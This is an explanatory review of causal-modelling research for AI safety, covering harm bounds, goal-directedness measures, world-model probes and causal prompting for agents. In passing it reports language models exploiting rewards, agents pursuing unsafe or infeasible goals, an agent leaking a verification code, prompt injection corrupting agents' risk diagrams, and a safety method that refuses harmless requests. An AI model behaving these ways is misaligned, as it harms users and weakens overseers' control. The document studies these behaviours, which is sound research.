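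The appendix correctly reduces harm to the probability that the default succeeds and the decision fails, but then gives the range for the probability that *both* succeed. The conference version by Bellot and colleagues has the same mismatch. The proof relies on Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, and their result, as *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) restates it, gives a different range:

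max(0, E_d0 − E_d) ≤ harm ≤ min(E_d0, 1 − E_d).

In the medical example before the second drug, 60% of patients recover with treatment 1 and 40% with treatment 0. If treatment 1 is the default, these rates alone imply that giving treatment 0 harms between 20% and 60% of patients. The printed formula gives 0% to 40%, but the minimum has to be at least 20%, because out of every 100 patients, 60 would have recovered with the default and only 40 recover with treatment 0.

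With this correction, behaviour still puts an upper limit on the harm an agent can believe it is doing, which is 40% for treatment 1. But an agent that maximises recoveries would not choose treatment 0 here. The decision it prefers has a success rate at least as high as the default's, so the minimum harm is always 0, and the records can't show that the agent thinks this decision does any harm.

### What if the agent falls short of the assumptions?

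Real agents will not know the exact effects of their decisions. Bellot and colleagues therefore let the agent's probabilities differ from the real ones by up to a set amount and look for the worst case. For the medical system, they allowed the probability of any event to be off by up to 10 percentage points and tried random distributions within that limit. The lower bounds fell from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88. The random search slightly missed the worst case. The first sum can drop from 0.4 + 0.2 to 0.3 + 0.1, and the second from 0 + 0.2 to 0 + 0.1, so the exact bounds are −0.6 and −0.9.

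An agent may also maximise imperfectly and ignore small differences in utility. The observer then has to show that the preference gap exceeds some threshold, not just zero. Bellot and colleagues give no figures for this, but in the case where the sum was 1.4, the gap was at least 0.4. The observer could still rule out treatment 0 for any agent that reliably acts on differences of that size.

Prediction is harder if the agent has learned a proxy, a goal that resembles the one its designers measured. Nothing can be predicted without an assumption about how the two goals are related. Bellot and colleagues suppose that when a patient recovers by the official measure, the agent's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time. The lower bounds for the medical system are then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82.

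They take this as a sign that useful bounds are possible even for agents with a proxy goal. But these formulas multiply a probability by 0.9 and subtract 1, so the result is always negative. The assumption covers only patients who recover, and an agent whose proxy counted every patient as a success would satisfy it but have no reason to prefer either treatment. The observer would also need to assume that the two measures usually agree when a patient does not recover. If they agree at least 90% of the time in both cases, the lower bound for the more predictable system becomes 0.9 × 1.4 − 1 = 0.26, which again rules out treatment 0.

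Knowing the causal structure helps an observer predict the agent's behaviour. For instance, if nothing unobserved affected both blood pressure and recovery, the patients who were already at level 1 would be a fair guide to everyone else. All of those given treatment 1 recovered, compared with half of those given treatment 0, so the medical system would choose treatment 1. But the agent must also believe this about the structure. Bellot and colleagues suggest telling it, which assumes it will update its world model accordingly.

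### What is still assumed

All these versions assume that the agent uses one consistent world model in both settings. The causal models also exclude feedback loops, which matter for an agent whose actions change what it later sees. An agent trained never to take certain harmful actions, whatever their expected utility, would need a different analysis. Bellot and colleagues leave out the agent's statements about its own plans, since these may not match what it later does.

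The formulas also assume unlimited data. In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) trained a neural network to estimate such ranges from limited data, though for causal effects in general, not agents' beliefs. On systems with two yes-or-no variables, its ranges contained the correct range in at least 99% of cases, even with only ten records. It took at most 25 milliseconds, while an older sampling method took more than a second. Bellot lists his affiliation in that paper as "Independent" instead of Google DeepMind, so he may have left the company.

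The examples in the 2025 paper are all small, constructed models. Bellot and colleagues did not train an agent, move it to a new setting and check whether it avoided the decisions their theorems rule out.

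## Do these results help make language models safe?

There is little evidence so far that the theorems make language models safer. Language models fit the theorems' assumptions loosely at best, and the programme's main experiment on language models does not use the theorems. Other researchers have used causal diagrams to make language-model agents refuse risky tasks more often, but that result does not depend on the theorems either.

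### Twelve uses for causality

Bellot's April 2025 post lists twelve ways in which causality research could help with risks from AI. Five concern predicting or monitoring behaviour. Researchers might work out what an AI system could ever learn from the available data, how well it will perform in new conditions, what it will do there, and when a proxy goal will diverge from the intended one. They might also check the plans it proposes. Some of this is supported by theorems, such as those that set limits on a predictor's error and on an agent's choices in a new environment. Plan-checking is only a proposal. Bellot argues that estimating the effects of a given plan is much easier than finding the best plan, so overseers could use their own data and knowledge to get a second opinion.

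Another four uses concern beliefs and mechanisms: recovering a system's world model, reading its beliefs from that model, explaining its decisions, and finding the right concepts for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The extraction theorems support the first. As an example of a belief, Bellot uses a system's view that age should not affect success in a job. He translates this roughly as "if I changed this person's age, my assessment would stay the same". Anyone with the system's causal model could calculate whether that is true. But his fairness theorem shows that an agent's past behaviour can't settle such questions, so the causal model would have to come from another source.

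Researchers have already used causal language to define harm, incentives and intention, and Ward and colleagues tried their definition on GPT-4. Bellot also hopes to define the loss of human agency, by asking whether a person's decision was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to cause the outcome. He admits it is unclear whether causal notions will fit every feature of AI systems that matters for safety.

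The last proposed use is to design better evaluations by borrowing from randomised trials, which isolate the effect of one change. The post reports no experiment testing this.

### How much of their ability do models use?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully language models use their capabilities towards a goal they are given. Bellot is a co-author. Earlier measures for AI often equated goal-directedness with success at a task, which confuses a weak model that tries hard with a strong one that doesn't. The new measure is

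goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-capability score − random score).

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each reading of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm. Averaging 16 readings would reduce the typical error to about 0.2 cm.

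With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair averages 17 cm. Suppose a model could average 16.8 cm if it made full use of its measuring skill, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 67%. A model that measures less well and could average at most 16.2 cm would score 100% for the same towers.

To estimate the full-capability score, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately. For the tower, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made similar errors and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

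In a second task, the model knows the blocks' heights and has to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third task adds building the towers, with a 20% chance that an action goes wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The fourth combines all of this with measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks.

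All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers. The length of the text the models had to keep track of did not explain the drop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the models ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still fell far short of its estimated capability.

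A model may score low even if it has goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with careful measuring. The test could also overestimate a model's goal-directedness, because it underestimates the model's capability if the model makes little effort even when it only has to measure one block.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the team queried the models in March and April 2025. The team also left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. *Just Do It!?* (2025) has newer figures for a different property of computer-use agents, "blind goal-directedness", which is the tendency to pursue a goal even when it is unsafe or infeasible. The average rate was 80.8%, with Claude Opus 4 lowest at 63.3% and GPT-5 among the models at 84.4% or more. The two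 findings are compatible, since an agent can do a task carelessly and still continue with one it should drop.

The block-stacking study needs no causal diagram and uses none of the causal theorems. It is relevant because those theorems assume agents do nearly as well as possible, by some standard, and the models it tested often did worse than their own skills allowed.

### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

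In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They mainly criticise a measure that Matt MacDermott, Everitt and others published in 2024, which scores an agent by how well its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it maximises a particular utility function.

One objection is that such measures don't separate having a goal from being able to reach it. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that is searching. The 2024 paper partly addresses this by proving that an agent can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. In the 2025 formula, the full-capability and random scores would be equal, so the result would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. That seems right for this case. Rajcic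 and Søgaard accept that separating capability from willingness could, in theory, handle such cases.

Their objection about how to specify a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. An experimenter can swap the cheese for bread, but there will always be finer distinctions left to test. The block-stacking study avoids this problem because the experimenters set the goal and the scoring. Overseers face it when they look for goals that nobody specified, which is a large part of what they want to do. But they may not need the finest description of a goal if they only want to predict whether a model will, for example, lock administrators out of its server.

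Goal-directedness is harder to measure when several agents interact. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Causal diagrams for several agents exist, but the computation needed to solve them grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This difficulty does not show that there is nothing to measure, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that a lack of measurement is not evidence of absence.

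They also doubt that looking inside a system will help. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights, the numbers set by training. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that many different sets of weights can implement the same goal, but concede that the failure might be due to the classifier. The experiment also differs from the method they criticise, which reads a network's activity while it runs, not its weights.

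Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. This does little to weaken Bellot's theorems, in which beliefs are already a way of describing behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard do not dismiss the measures, but they want researchers to state the assumptions and to study agents in realistic simulations with other agents. They acknowledge that designing these simulations would require predicting how people will use agents.

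### Reading a model's map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite Bellot's limits paper in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* as one reason to think that behaviour alone is not enough to judge whether an agent is pursuing a goal. An agent that takes a wrong turn may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be pursuing it with a mistaken map.

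Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a grid drawn in text and asked it to move to a goal square. It did worse on grids that were larger or had more walls, but equally well when they rotated or reflected a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt.

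To find the model's own map of the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict what each square contained from the model's internal activity. The best probes were right for about 70% of squares. The maps they decoded showed roughly where the model and the goal were, but often missed walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers take this as evidence that many of the errors come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

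That figure probably overstates how much the map explains. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so even a badly wrong map would make some mistakes look sensible. The decoded map also agreed with slightly fewer of the model's moves overall than the real grid did, about 83% compared with 87%. The decoded maps accounted for more of the moves when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes a match easier.

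It is not yet clear that the model uses this map to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity and found an effect only when they changed all layers at once. Bellot's post recommends this kind of intervention for interpretability, since changing a representation that matters should change the output.

### Do language models meet the assumptions?

The title of Bellot's July 2025 talk refers to safety guarantees. So far, these guarantees all depend on the agent meeting certain conditions, and it is doubtful that language models meet them.

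**A stable utility.** An agent with one fixed utility should not work harder because someone tells it to "really go for it", or collect a key that opens nothing. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested five models that had to choose their own learning goals. Some exploited the reward instead of learning broadly, while others did poorly throughout. The consistent ranking in the block-stacking study suggests a stable tendency to make more or less effort, which is not the same as a stable utility. A more complicated utility, with a penalty for long answers, might explain the careless measuring, but an observer would have to know that penalty to predict what the model will do.

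The theorems start from a fixed list of variables or states, but a conversation or a company's computer network does not come with one. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026), which argues for giving AI systems world models, concedes that some domains may not have a well-defined set of states. It is also unclear whose variables an extracted model would use. Levine describes work by John Wentworth and David Lorell on conditions under which the hidden variables of two models that make the same predictions must translate into each other. A language model's concepts may not meet those conditions.

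*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) did not test language models, but its experiments on small artificial systems show how much the choice of variables can matter. It compared planners that predict the effects of their actions and reject unsafe actions. Safety violations were scored on a scale where 0 is a planner with a perfect simulator and 1 is a planner that ignores the effects of its actions. The causal model scored 0.25 when it was given the right variables, and the best non-causal rival scored 0.31. When the causal model had to learn its own variables, it scored 0.68, worse than all the rivals. Madapathi also withdrew an earlier claim of a 36-fold safety improvement because the model behind it had learned a causal graph with no arrows.

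**Low regret across many goals** is the hardest condition to meet, because small shortfalls multiply. An agent that does 99% as well as possible on each sub-goal would do only 37% as well as possible on a chain of 100, and less than 1% as well on a chain of 500. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if goals can be any length, an imperfect agent's failure rate gets arbitrarily close to 100% on some of them. The proof covers agents that do not randomise and that consider only the goal and the current state. It is consistent with the 2025 extraction theorem, which fixes a maximum goal length, but it means that overseers can't keep getting more accurate models from such an agent just by setting longer goals.

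Lu and colleagues suggest checking one transition at a time instead, using only goals that depend on it. If an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on these goals, with 50 attempts and a true probability of 50%, their bound limits the error to about 4 percentage points. This holds even if the agent performs very badly on other goals. However, their algorithm needs the true probability as an input to issue a certificate, so it can only test whether an agent knows something the overseer already knows.

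*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), by Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, is also about partial rather than complete world models. It proves that an agent that can reliably carry out a set of skills described in language, such as picking up an uncovered block, must have a predictive model of the parts of the world those skills involve. Language models could more plausibly meet this condition. But the result doesn't guarantee a predictive model where the agent lacks the relevant skills, and overseers may need predictions there too.

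### Causal models as tools for agents

Developers can also give causal models to language-model agents without assuming that the agents already have them. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), Hahm, Jin and colleagues had a language model draw a causal influence diagram of its task, including possible harms. They put a text version in the agent's prompt and let the model revise the diagram after each step.

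In one test, a user asked a phone agent to share the latest message, which contained a verification code. An agent with an ordinary safety prompt noted that it should not share sensitive information, then shared the code anyway. The agent with the diagram asked for consent first.

On 35 risky phone tasks, GPT-4o with the diagram refused 80.0%, roughly three times as many as with the ordinary safety prompt. When it could not revise the diagram, it refused only 37.1%. On a test of harmful computer code, where the risk is usually visible from the start, revision made almost no difference to the refusal rate (46.9% versus 46.4%, compared with 30.8% for the safety prompt). The method roughly tripled the cost of each action. It also led agents to refuse some harmless requests, such as buying distilled water on the dark web.

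These gains are useful, but they may not come from causality. Hahm and colleagues did not compare the diagram with an equally long list of risks that the agent updated in the same way. The diagram's accuracy also depends on the model that draws it. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes added false entries to it when a message on the phone contained malicious instructions.

In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) tested whether causal models make agents more capable. They argue that an agent may learn from records that a shipment usually follows a payment update. If a hidden factor causes both, changing the payment will not have the effect the agent expects, much as in the example of the neighbour's garden diary. Their system, CausalCompose, uses repeated responses to the agent's actions to work out which parts of the environment affect which.

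| Tasks completed | No world model | Model of usual sequences | True causal graph | CausalCompose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 41.8% | 37.3% | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| Retail service | 38.1% | 33.3% | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Airline service | 18.2% | 33.3% | 23.8% | 39.1% |

CausalCompose did best in all three settings, but on the household tasks, having the true causal graph was barely better than having no world model. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, highlighting the current goal raised success with the true graph from 45% to 75% without changing the graph. Song and Cai conclude that agents need causal information in a form they can act on. They also caution that results without confidence intervals are not precise rankings.

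*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 extraction theorem as a reason to train language models to simulate the environments in which agents work. The theorem concerns what an already capable agent must have learned, so it does not show that such training will help. In *From Word to World* (2025), which provides more direct evidence, suitably trained language models kept track of a changing environment over long periods and helped agents make safer decisions. The benefits depended heavily on the environment's complexity and on how well the training data covered the agents' behaviour, so the simulators may be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where overseers would most need them.
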